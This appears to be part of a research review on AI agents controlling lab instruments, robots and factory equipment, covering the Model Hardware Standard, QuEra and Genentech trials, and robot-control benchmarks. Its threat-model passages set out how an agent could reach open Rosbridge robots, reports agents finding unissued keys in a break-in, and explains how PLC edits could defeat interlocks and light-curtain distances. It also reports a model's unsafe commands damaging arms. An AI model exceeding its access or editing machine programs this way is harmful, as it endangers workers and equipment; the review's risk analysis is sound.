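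Opus 4.1 could not get past connecting to the robot, but within a year Opus 4.7 did it in minutes, and Anthropic says it had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills. The speed comparison is less informative, because the human teams were learning about the robot as they went and a model types far faster than people do. The samples are also very small, at two teams and three trials, and all the data comes from the company that sells the model. Anthropic admits that its staff, who use Claude every day, may have felt its absence more than other people would.

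The Go2 robot has a programming library and many online guides, so the model mainly had to tell good advice from bad. A robot with a closed interface or no useful documentation would be a harder test. A trial by an outside laboratory would be stronger evidence.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Project Fetch used one robot at a time. A laboratory may have a dozen instruments from different makers, and an experiment can need several of them in turn. On 27 August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for AI agents to operate such equipment. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) reports that MHS works with Claude, OpenAI's models and open-source models.

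Each device gets a driver with two basic commands, "read" and "write". For example, an agent can read a heating block's temperature or write a new value to change it. The driver also makes the device visible on the network in a standard form, so agents and other devices can find it without a separate translation program for every pair.

Facts that the code does not reveal go into tags, which are notes in ordinary language. The owner can type them or let an agent interview her about the equipment. The driver uses the tags to produce a reference file that any agent can read to learn what the device can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply. If the owner has set a limit of 95 °C for the heating block and an agent tries to set it to 120 °C, the driver should reject the command, whatever reasons the model gives. This protects against a model's mistakes only where someone knew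 the right limit and entered it, and a software limit is not the same as a certified safety controller.

An agent can send these commands through MCP, by typing them on a command line, or from a program it has written. The last method matters most for fast or long jobs, because the model does not have to run before every step. In Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how far the beam had moved, and tried again. It then used the results to write an ordinary script that aligns the laser with a single command. The script runs without the model and follows the same rules every time.

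*Model Hardware Standard*, an article by the technology firm noze, points out that laboratories already had an open standard for instruments, SiLA 2, which has existed since 2018. MHS adds a description of each device, including its physical limits, written for a language model to read.

As of 20 November 2026, Anthropic still described MHS as a research preview that it planned to make open source. noze reported that at the end of August the standard's text, its licence and a written security model were unpublished, and that there were no public tests for checking whether a driver follows the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot yet examine how a driver enforces its limits. *OpenMHP*, a publicly available package with a similar name, has much the same aim, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention it.

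Anthropic's claim that MHS cuts integration from weeks or months to "hours or minutes" fits some early results better than others. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers took about eight hours to write the drivers and the program that coordinates them. A student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in under a week. At Janelia, adding a camera to a microscope that already used MHS took minutes instead of days. Minutes seem realistic for adding a device to a working system, and hours or days for setting up a new system.

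### QuEra's laser

The quantum computer maker QuEra has published the strongest measurements of a controller developed through MHS. Its computers use lasers to control individual atoms, and each laser must stay at an extremely precise frequency. Layers of feedback hold it there, and engineers call this state a lock. A knock or a temperature change can break the lock and stop the computer.

Restoring it is awkward because the laser can settle at several frequencies. After a disturbance, it may be stable at the wrong one and look locked. The operator has to move a coarse adjustment far enough to push the laser out of the wrong setting, ease off in time to catch the right one, and then check the result with an independent wavelength measurement. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to do this, plus travel time if the failure happens at night. Four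 of the company's specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, but it handled only the failures they had thought of.

QuEra then gave Claude control of a test system with about $700,000 worth of equipment, within limits that people had set. Claude proposed a way to recover the lock, tried it on the laser, read the instruments and revised its program, often through the night. QuEra (2026) states in its press release that engineers reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof of success. The laser expert among them stopped the agent more than once from pursuing ideas that seemed right but were wrong.

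The finished program reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and chooses a recovery. QuEra tested it 100 times on each of seven kinds of disturbance, without specifying which kind in advance. The program restored the correct frequency in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for the easier disturbances and about 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. The same condition of the test equipment caused all five failures, and the program correctly reported each one. Over the weeks of the project, the laser also jumped to a wrong frequency 43 times on its own and recovered automatically every time.

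The 99.3% therefore measures a program that Claude wrote, not decisions Claude made while the laser was running. Feedback electronics handle the fastest layer of control, correcting the laser within microseconds. Claude's code works at a higher level and intervenes when the electronics lose the lock.

In a second task, the AI stayed involved during operation. The quality of the lock depends on twelve settings that affect one another. Claude tried about 12,500 combinations, measuring the noise after each, and the system reversed any change that broke the lock. The tuning cut the noise to a fifth of its earlier level, and the lock held for about 19 hours unattended, whereas before it had dropped 1.6 times an hour. QuEra then measured the noise with an instrument not used in the tuning. Claude's settings did as well as a specialist's over most of the range and removed a disturbance near 220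 kilohertz that the specialist's had left. The agent also found good settings for a second laser wavelength in one night.

QuEra reported these results itself, to promote its computers, and obtained them on a test system. It planned to move the recovery program to live machines next. Even so, 700 timed trials and an independent noise measurement are much better evidence than a video. The two tasks suited an agent unusually well because instruments could show within seconds whether each attempt had worked, and a failed attempt did no lasting damage.

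### Foam in the samples

Genentech, a biotechnology company, used MHS to automate a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. The test requires a machine that moves liquids, a robotic arm and a plate reader, which measures the samples optically. Claude had to find good speeds for drawing up water and a protein solution. According to noze, Genentech's experts considered the speeds it chose reasonable, and it recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

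Protein solutions foam easily. Bubbles change how much liquid the pipette draws up and interfere with the level sensors and the final measurement. When this caused an error, Claude retried in the same well (a small cup in the plate) with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers had to explain that the errors were physical failures, not software bugs. Once they told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson was added to instructions it can reuse.

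Here, each retry with new settings made the sample worse. Retrying this way is sensible for many software errors, and a failed attempt usually leaves the program unchanged. According to noze, QuEra met a related limit because Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment. Claude also stopped to ask permission before steps that seemed even slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. QuEra's team preferred this to too little caution.

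Researchers at Carnegie Mellon tested the safeguards by creating six faults, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, so the test covered only problems they already knew to look for. Foam is harder to guard against because the devices are all working as designed.

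The same group used MHS to measure how a sample responds to different doses. The strongest dose in the first run was too high for the plate reader, so the agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and repeated the experiment without help. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, also claims to have shown recovery from errors with no user involved. In the Carnegie Mellon run, the bad result appeared in data the agent was already receiving, whereas Claude had no such direct sign of the foam at Genentech.

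### Who supplied the cable, the permissions and the goal

People who talk about AI systems "connecting themselves" to robots could mean any part of this process. In the cases above, the physical connection already existed and someone else had chosen the goal. The model's part was mostly the software work needed to pursue that goal through the connection.

| Case | Physical connection | Permissions | Goal | What the model worked out |
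|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Fetch, June 2026 | A researcher plugged in the laptop | The researcher approved commands | The researcher's prompt | Which interface to use and how to read the sensors |
| *ROS MCP Server* | The owner put the robot on a network | The owner started rosbridge | The user's request | Which topics exist and how to format a command |
| QuEra's laser | Engineers built the test system | Engineers set the limits | Engineers asked for a way to restore the lock | How to recognise and correct each disturbance |
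| Genentech's protein test | Staff supplied the instruments | Staff gave Claude access through MHS | Staff chose the experiment | Pipetting speeds and some error recovery |

The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* relays Anthropic's statement that a Genentech scientist sent Claude a PDF of an experiment and Claude carried it out autonomously. This example sounds the most independent, but it follows the same pattern as the others: the scientist had designed the experiment, and the equipment already had MHS descriptions.

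The model's part is not trivial. Connecting to the robot held up a team of four for half a day in 2025, and writing laboratory drivers has long required specialists. When a model can do this in minutes, the difficulty of the software no longer protects a machine from an agent that can reach it. The remaining protection comes from the need for a cable and a password, and from the limits built into the device.

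Some machines are already on a network, so nobody needs to connect a cable. Rosbridge, for instance, by default accepts commands without a password from any program that can reach it. An agent on the same network could find a robot running Rosbridge and send it a velocity message in the way described above. If the robot required a password, an agent might still find one, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in found digital keys that nobody had given them. That attack was on servers, however, and no agent in this section's cases looked for a robot that nobody had asked it to use.

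A standard way to discover machines makes them easier for everyone on the network to find, including an agent that should not have access. It also gives owners one place to set limits and, in Strands Robots, a command that stops every robot at once. Anthropic says it will use the preview to develop more safety tests and publish the findings when it makes MHS open source.

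## Controlling a robot's movement with a language model

Language models are fast enough to instruct a pipetting robot, which can wait a minute for its next step, but too slow to correct the joints of a robot that is losing its balance. They can still control movement in less direct ways. By late 2026 they had written programs that made simulated robots walk, and they had steered real robots through neural networks that people had already trained. The newest models can also set the position of a robot arm's gripper well enough to finish some simple tasks without such a network.

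### Four ways to control a body

The broadest comparison of these methods is Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). It tested twelve models from five developers, including Anthropic, on simulated robots and on a real Unitree Go2, the robot dog from Project Fetch. It connected the models to the robots in four ways.

| Method | What the model outputs | When the model has to run |
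|---|---|---|
| Setting motor commands directly | Numbers, such as the torque (turning force) for each joint | Before every command |
| Writing a controller | A program that turns sensor readings into commands | Before the robot moves, and again to revise the program |
| Training a policy | A scoring formula, a network design and a training schedule | Before and during training |
| Steering a pretrained policy | Instructions such as "forward at 0.3 metres per second" | Every few seconds |

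The third method uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. A program lets a small neural network move a simulated robot, gives each attempt a score called the reward, and adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring movements more likely. The language model writes the formula for the reward and chooses the other settings. The finished network is fast enough to run on its own.

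For a walking robot, a pretrained policy often takes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning speed, and moves the legs to match. For an arm, the policy may be a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and outputs the arm's motions.

Researchers use "direct control" for two different things. On a legged robot, it can mean setting the torque of every motor. On an arm, it usually means specifying where the gripper should go next, while ordinary software works out the joint angles. Controlling an arm this way is much easier, partly because an arm bolted to a table stays in place while the model computes.

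### A controller for a balancing pendulum

Suppose a motor has to balance a metre-long rod with a one-kilogram weight at the top. Gravity tips the rod over unless the motor pushes back. A controller needs two readings, the angle from upright in radians and the angular speed in radians per second:

```python
def controller(angle, speed):
    return -30 * angle - 9 * speed
```

The result is the torque in newton metres. The first term pushes against the lean, harder the further the rod leans. The second term resists movement. Without it, the rod would swing past upright, lean the other way and keep swinging.

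When the rod is at rest and leaning by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), gravity pulls it outwards with a torque of about 1 newton metre. The controller applies −3 newton metres, which leaves about 2 to push the rod back. If the rod is 0.02 radians from upright and returning at 0.2 radians per second, its speed is −0.2 and the controller applies −0.6 + 1.8 = 1.2 newton metres. This torque is positive, so the motor brakes the rod before it overshoots.

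A language model may need several seconds to write those two lines, but a cheap processor can then run them a thousand times a second without the model. The model's slowness matters only while it is writing or correcting the code. To correct it, the model runs the program, reads the results and changes the formula or its two numbers. A controller for a walking robot has many more readings and outputs, but the model still writes the code and the processor still runs it.

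Researchers tried early versions of this approach before today's agents existed. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Jacky Liang and colleagues at Google had a language model write short robot programs that called existing functions for seeing and moving. The model could combine the robot's existing skills but did not create new ones. *Language to Rewards* (2023), also from Google, had a language model write a reward formula instead, and a separate optimisation program searched for movements that scored well. A person could then ask in words for a movement nobody had programmed, and the fast calculations stayed outside the language model.

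### The timing sum

Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. A model answering without a separate reasoning step issues one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so it would have to be roughly 200 to 400 times faster. With a high reasoning setting, a typical turn took 15 to 60 seconds, which is 1,200 to 5,000 times too slow.

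If the pendulum starts one degree from upright and the motor does nothing, it falls to horizontal in about 1.7 seconds, before a model with such a delay could send its second command.

To keep this delay from deciding the result of every test, the researchers paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command. Their direct-control scores for legged robots and simple machines therefore measure how well a model chooses commands when delay has no effect. These scores are upper bounds, and the same model would do far worse on a real robot. The researchers did not pause the simulator for the robot arm, so the arm results already include the delay.

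Models are expected to become faster, but even a hundredfold increase would raise today's rate to only 20 to 40 commands a second. The practical ways to keep a robot balanced are therefore a written controller or a trained network.

### Results by method

The average score across nearly all the tests rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, but scores differed widely between the methods.

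| Method | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | Robot dog, balancing and standing up | Claude Opus 4.6 kept it balanced but could not stand it up |
| Direct commands | Robot arm, 40 kitchen tasks | 0 to 5.5% success, depending on the model |
| Written controller | Robot dog, balancing | Nearly two seconds for the best models |
| Any of the first three methods | Unitree G1 humanoid, standing up from a collapsed position | No success by any model |
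| Steering a walking policy | Robot dog, eleven navigation tasks | Best score 54 out of 100 |
| Steering a VLA | Robot arm, the same 40 kitchen tasks | Far better than direct commands, worse than the VLA alone |

All of these results come from simulation, usually with 35 trials for each model and setting, and with 200 for the kitchen tasks. The researchers considered two seconds of balance long enough to show that the robot was stable. But the result is weaker because they reset the simulation between attempts so that a model could revise its controller, and only a few models ever wrote one that balanced the robot well the first time. When the robot dog could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

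On the simple machines, nearly all models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller, even though engineers usually train the policies of walking robots. A model that trains a policy has to design a reward, wait for the training to finish and guess which of several choices caused a bad result, while a mistake in a short program shows up within seconds. The exception was a pinball-like game the researchers had invented, in which only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy. Anthropic also tests how much Claude could contribute to AI research by having it train a network for a four-legged robot.

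Most of the improvement between generations came in later attempts, because newer models learned more from their mistakes. On the pendulum and the pinball game, old and new models did about equally well on their first try, except for Mythos Preview on the pendulum.

A few exact numbers helped these models control robots more than extra visual detail did. With the arm, the main difficulty was locating things precisely. The researchers gave the models a cursor, a small red cross that a model could move over the gripper camera's picture to ask which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Colour-coded depth maps gave similar information for the whole picture but made little difference. For the walking robot, a compass reading helped every model, while most changes to the picture had little effect.

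In the VLA steering test, a published VLA called MolmoAct proposed a movement at each step, and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it. Surprisingly, every language model did worse this way than MolmoAct did alone on the 40 tasks familiar to MolmoAct. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct's proposals when accepting them would have succeeded.

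The researchers then wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. Several models succeeded in some trials of these tasks, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share. Each model had only 36 trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Earlier Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often when it was failing as when it was competent, whereas Opus 4.5 and its successors had begun to accept them less often when it was failing.

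A pretrained policy handled the real robot dog's walking, and the researchers asked the models to take it once around the office corridors using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever harness or extra help it had. Some walked the robot past the opening of a corridor without turning. Others treated the turn as complete and the robot as well inside the corridor, then turned it again and sent it back the way it had come. In other runs, Opus 4.6 misjudged a bin as out of the way and walked the robot into it, and Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards the reflection of its target in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot. The robot's legs worked properly throughout, but the models lost track of where it was.

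### Walking controllers written by newer models

Berman and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that frontier models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. Results published in November narrow that claim. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 an hour each to write a controller as a single Python file without neural networks. The tasks were all simulated and included controlling a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. The researchers, from the investment firm EQT, the company Redpine and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, ran 330 sessions and graded each controller on starting conditions the model had not seen.

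In the hardest speed test, a controller had to cover a set distance and reach 90% of the score of a network trained by reinforcement learning. Agents produced a controller that passed in one of nine sessions with the hopper, three of nine with the walker, and three of nine with the humanoid. The best humanoid controller scored 6,315 and walked faster than the trained network, which scored 5,579.

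The successful humanoid controllers used textbook designs. One of them, SIMBICON, cycles through a few target poses and swings the leg further forward when the body is moving too fast, much as a person who stumbles takes a longer step. For the hopper and walker, the agents instead wrote a program that tried many settings for a simple formula. Neither result required a new theory of walking, but an engineer without experience of legged robots would find either hard to produce in an hour.

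All three controllers that had passed the speed test failed when the researchers made the humanoid's motors 20% weaker. When the agents knew in advance that they would face such changes, two of nine sessions produced a controller that was both fast and robust. A network trained with varied physics and pushes did not achieve both. But no agent's controller passed a test with pushes of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object, while a network trained for pushes, noise and delays did.

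These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. The humanoid in ControlHarbor is a standard research figure that starts upright, while Anthropic asked for a model of a commercial robot to get up after starting in a heap on the floor. Published solutions for the standard figures are also common in the text used to train language models, which is why Berman and colleagues added a game of their own. Wei and colleagues did not test any controller on hardware.

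Agents have also written controllers for robot hands. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to play the piano with two simulated robot hands. The program outputs 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds, far faster than Astra could produce them one at a time. Astra improved the program through practice, without seeing a finished solution.

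In *SEAR* (2026), an agent spent two and a half hours improving how a physical robot hand types on a number pad. The quality of the language model mattered most on the study's harder tasks. When given tools that reported where objects were, a text-only model sometimes beat one that could also read images. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, RAX, which revises its programs for seeing and moving as it practises on physical robots. Its weights stay the same, and the improvement accumulates in the code, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

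Programs written by a language model can also generate training data for a policy. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) had a frontier model write control programs that could read exact information from the simulator, such as the positions of objects. It then used recordings of those programs running to train a small VLA that received only camera images and the robot's own joint readings, as a real robot would. This transferred the slow frontier model's knowledge of the task to a network fast enough to control the robot.

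### Moving an arm without a pretrained policy

The results for robot arms changed most after July. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks. Astra output a position, an angle and a gripper opening for one or both arms. Ordinary software then planned the path and sent the joint commands 25 times a second. No trained network operated between Astra and the robot, and nobody had trained Astra for these tasks.

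Over 2,100 trials Astra completed 22.5% of the tasks, more than any of the 40 pretrained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 managed 0.9% with the same software, so the skill is new and does not belong to language models in general. Success rates show how uneven it is:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best public policy overall |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
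| Standard and randomised scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra arranged number blocks into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, while no publicly available policy exceeded 5%. It built a tower in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best policy, and in one attempt it knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. The comparison slightly favours Astra because it received a written description of each task and the pretrained policies did not.

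Astra could correct its movements based on what it saw. It still picked up the object in three of eight trials when the researchers randomly shifted every movement by about 10 centimetres, and in four of eight when they secretly reversed the directions of its commands. But when it was shown an example of the task beforehand, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with a text description. One explanation the researchers offer is that Astra already understood what to do but lacked the precision to do it.

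A study of individual movements supports this. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had Astra state the purpose of each movement, then judged whether the movement had achieved it, across 12 sets of tasks. Choosing the wrong object, category or order accounted for only 0.2% of failed movements. Most failures happened in gripping, and three in five of those happened as the gripper closed, typically because it pinched an edge or narrowly missed. Half of Astra's successful attempts included at least one failed movement that it later recovered from. It recovered from only about a third of its alignment errors, such as a plug not quite meeting its socket, and further tries did not help much. Sometimes it continued the carrying movement after it had dropped the object.

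That study also used Astra as the judge. On 400 movements that people labelled, its verdict on success or failure matched theirs 79% of the time, and the labellers later accepted most of the verdicts that differed from their own. That is enough to trust the large differences between kinds of failure, but probably not the small ones.

Giving the model lower-level control makes the task harder still. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a 20% success rate when frontier models controlled a robot arm's joints directly. It also found that the models planned movements of similar size regardless of how long they were supposed to last, which suggests that the models handle timing poorly.

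### The same models on real arms

Zhang and colleagues had to stop their tests on real robots because Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt. Success at the same tasks in simulation had given little indication of this problem, because a simulated arm that hits a table causes no damage.

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) got much further with real arms in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*. They tested nine models in fifteen configurations on six RoboDojo tasks, with 120 trials per configuration. Before any movement, one piece of software cut the command back to what the arm could physically do, and another limited how far the arm could travel in one step. These limits prevent sudden large movements whatever command the model sends.

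The best models scored 45 to 48%, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 almost level. The score counts partial progress, so a model that put two of three objects into a safe earned half the points. Models seldom finished a whole task within the limit of 40 movements. Real hardware also has faults that simulators often leave out, such as arms that sag slightly, and stronger models noticed and allowed for them. In the bowl-stacking task, for example, a gripper holding the thin rim of a bowl gives almost the same reading as an empty one. The better models lifted the bowl to check, while the weaker ones kept letting go of bowls they already held. In a task that required standing bottles upright, the best configurations of the nine models stood up one bottle in 6 of 180 trials and never managed two in the same trial.

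From July to October, the best score doubled about every 54 days. This trend covers only four months, and one more doubling would bring the score close to its maximum of 100%, so the rate is weak evidence of how performance on harder tasks will change. Leet and colleagues think allowing more movements would raise the completion rates but take more time. In another study they describe, Astra succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task set-ups on real robot arms, including folding a towel, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

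Anthropic has reported a further improvement with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. According to Wei and colleagues, the model had a 64.9% success rate at simulated manipulation in the company's internal tests, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. In those tests, the model could call existing tools for perception and motion. The 64.9% figure comes only from Anthropic.

### Gemini Robotics and other pretrained policies

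Robot developers mostly take the fourth route and put a large, slow model that interprets the task above a fast network that moves the body, so the large model doesn't have to keep up with the motors. Google's Gemini Robotics is the best-known family of this kind. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the 2025 version paired a vision-language model with a smaller action model. That version worked with robotic arms and hands. In Helix, a 2025 system from the robot maker Figure AI, the slow model passes a summary of the scene and the goal to a fast network that runs 200 times a second.

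On 30 July 2026 Google extended the approach to whole humanoids. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) describes this as control "from feet to fingertips". According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*, one model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles reasoning and planning. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images and instructions into movement. In one demonstration, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 picked up a watering can, walked to some shelves and put the can in a bin. In others it tied knots with a five-fingered hand. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reports that Google considers the robot's movements too slow.

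Google described the footage as real-time and fully autonomous. But Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* points out that the company had trained the model specifically for every task in the video, using examples from human operators, videos and simulations. The demonstration therefore shows how well the system performs tasks it has practised, not that it could do any household job a person gave it. Google released a successor on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, claims that it has better dexterity, reliability and safety.

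Other laboratories use the same division of labour for humanoids. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes several systems in which a vision-language model gives goals to a learned controller for the whole body. In one of them, LeVERB, the vision-language model sends the controller learned codes for movements instead of words. *METATRON* (2026) keeps one trained controller fixed for each type of humanoid and lets people or coding agents write new skills as ordinary programs on top of it. An agent can then add a skill without training anything, because the controller already keeps the body upright.

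The robot company Galbot tested how much such a controller adds to a general model. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) found that Astra beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 simulated humanoid tasks when it steered pretrained whole-body controllers. On a selection of RoboDojo tasks, Astra and a VLA together succeeded 48% of the time. Adding the VLA also cut the text and image data Astra processed per attempt from about 23 million tokens (the small units in which a model reads and writes) to 12 million. Astra still struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand by itself.

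### How much the low-level weakness matters

Berman and colleagues argue that it hardly matters whether a language model can drive motors, because it needs "only access to a competent controller" to act capably in the world. They also argue that tests of a model by itself will understate what it can do inside a complete robot. For walking, this is largely right. Commercial robot dogs already come with a policy that keeps them upright, so an agent connected to one doesn't have to send 83 commands a second. The test that left the simulated humanoid lying on the floor is therefore the wrong one for judging the risk.

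The argument is weaker where good policies do not exist. MolmoAct completed none of three new tasks in familiar kitchens, and Google trained Gemini Robotics 2 separately for the tasks it demonstrated. A language model can supply the understanding these policies lack, but its imprecision then becomes a problem again when the robot touches something. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, three frontier models failed every test task in RoboWorld, a collection of simulations meant to resemble real physical work. They succeeded in 18 to 35% of some easier tasks with fixed arms.

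A pretrained policy also doesn't help a model navigate. The models that failed the office circuit had a working policy for walking. In simulation, Berman and colleagues gave models a map of a hallway and asked for the whole sequence of walking commands in advance. Most could complete a short course after a few practice runs, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never completed a longer one, even after twenty. During the arm tasks, the researchers also deleted most of the earlier history from the models' input, which made little difference for nearly all the models. The models were reacting to the last few steps and did not build a lasting picture of the scene.

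This evidence on spatial memory is several months old, and the studies of Astra and its rivals mostly cover tabletop tasks, where everything stays in view. Astra's 38.7% on RoboDojo's memory tasks suggests some progress, but remembering which object somebody pointed to is easier than remembering the way around a building. Nobody appears to have repeated the office circuit with the newest models.

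Commercial use and misuse call for different standards of success. A company running a robot through a night shift needs it to succeed nearly every time, at a reasonable speed, without breaking anything. Even the best results on real robot arms fall far short of that. Someone worried about an agent misusing a robot has to consider that one success may be enough, and that the agent may be able to try many times. A success rate of one in three is already high in that case, and the important questions are which pretrained policies the robot contains and who can send them commands.

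## Changing the control software of machines already in use

An AI agent with an engineer's login to a working factory robot could change most of what the robot does. Replacing the firmware would be much harder, because modern machines usually accept only updates digitally signed by the maker. A separate safety controller also stops the arm in dangerous situations, whatever the main program commands. Robots in homes and public places often have weaker protection. Language models already write programs for industrial controllers, but researchers have tested most of these programs in software and very few on physical equipment.

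### One factory cell, layer by layer

Suppose a robot arm takes metal castings from a conveyor and loads them into a milling machine. A fence surrounds the arm, with a gate for maintenance and a light curtain (a row of infrared beams) where workers bring in new castings. A rugged computer called a programmable logic controller, or PLC, coordinates the equipment. It reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a cycle called a scan, which often repeats every few milliseconds.

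Details vary between makers, but a modern cell typically has these layers:

| Part of the cell | What an agent with an engineer's login could edit | What it could not normally change that way |
|---|---|---|
| PLC | The program that orders the steps and waits for sensors | Firmware, which needs the maker's signature |
| Robot program | Positions, paths and speeds | The limits that the safety controller enforces |
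| Movement controller | A few settings, such as the weight of the gripper | The code that turns paths into joint commands, which needs the maker's signature |
| Motor drives | Some tuning values | Firmware, which needs the maker's signature |
| Safety controller | Usually nothing | Its program, which has a separate password and which a safety engineer must test again after any change |

An engineer's laptop normally holds the software and passwords for the PLC and the robot program, so an agent running on that laptop could change both without breaking into anything. It could alter the arm's path or remove the rule that the arm must wait for the milling machine's door to open. Many PLCs have a key switch that blocks new programs and has to be turned by hand at the cabinet. The switch doesn't protect the machine if staff leave it in the position that allows remote changes.

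The safety controller is designed to protect people, so it would not stop the arm from driving a casting into the milling machine at a permitted speed. An agent limited to ordinary edits could therefore still do expensive damage.

### How signed updates work

A signature protects a machine's firmware in much the same way as Secure Boot protects the kernel on a PC.

1. The maker runs the finished update through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single character in the file produces a different number.
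2. The maker combines this number with a secret key to produce the signature, and sends the signature out with the file.
3. The machine calculates the number again from the file it has received. It then uses a public key, which the maker stored in it at the factory, to check that the signature matches.
4. It compares version numbers, so that nobody can reinstall an old version with a known flaw.
5. If both checks succeed, it installs the update, often in a spare area of memory so that the old version remains available.

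The public key can check signatures but not produce them, so an agent that changed even one instruction in the firmware would need the maker's secret key to sign the new version, however well it could program. Some older equipment accepts unsigned firmware.

A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the software is safe. If an agent inserted harmful code into the maker's source files before the maker signed the update, every machine would accept the update. The maker's signature also does not usually cover the customer's own PLC and robot programs, because customers need to be able to change them.

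### Stops, speed limits and force limits

The emergency-stop buttons, the gate and the light curtain each connect to the safety controller through two separate circuits. If either circuit opens, the safety controller halts the arm and cuts power to its motors, and brakes hold the joints in place. The PLC receives a signal that the arm has stopped, but its program cannot prevent the stop.

The safety controller can also limit speed by checking the movement of the joints and stopping the arm if it goes too fast, for example above 250 millimetres per second while a person inside the fence is teaching it new positions. An arm that works beside people without a fence may need a force limit too. The arm estimates contact force from its motor currents or torque sensors and stops when the force exceeds a set value.

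These protections work independently of the main program, but the engineers who design them still make assumptions about how the arm will move. To decide how far from the arm to put a light curtain, they use the formula

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

where *S* is the minimum distance, *K* is the speed of an approaching person (usually 1.6 metres per second), *T* is the time the whole system needs to stop, and *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach through the beams. If the arm stops within 0.5 seconds, the curtain must be 0.8 metres away, plus the allowance. Now suppose an agent rewrites the robot program so that the arm moves faster and needs 0.7 seconds to stop. The distance should now be 1.12 metres plus the allowance, but the curtain is still where it was. It works exactly as designed, and a person may still reach the arm before it has stopped. Engineers avoid this by measuring the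 stopping time at the highest possible speed, or by having the safety controller enforce a lower one.

### Programs for industrial controllers

Engineers write many PLC programs in Structured Text, a language that resembles Pascal. In 2024 a system called LLM4PLC used language models to write such programs. It sent errors from a compiler and a formal verification tool back to the model, and an engineer guided the process. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that LLM4PLC raised the success rate on a manufacturing testbed from 47% to 72%. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process with several cooperating agents. Its verification tool checked whether a program followed stated rules, such as never running a pump while its tank is empty.

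Three studies from the second half of 2026 used larger sets of tasks. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested single program blocks and code that had to fit into an existing plant project. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to simulated machinery and checked whether the job got done.

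| Work | Tasks | Programs that compiled | Programs that behaved correctly | Physical plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Manufacturing testbed | Not reported separately | 72% overall success | One handling demonstration |
| Liu and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 23 | 100% | 68% (easy), 42.3% (medium) | No, a simulation |
| Tu and colleagues, single blocks | 117 | 99.2% | 72.6% | No |
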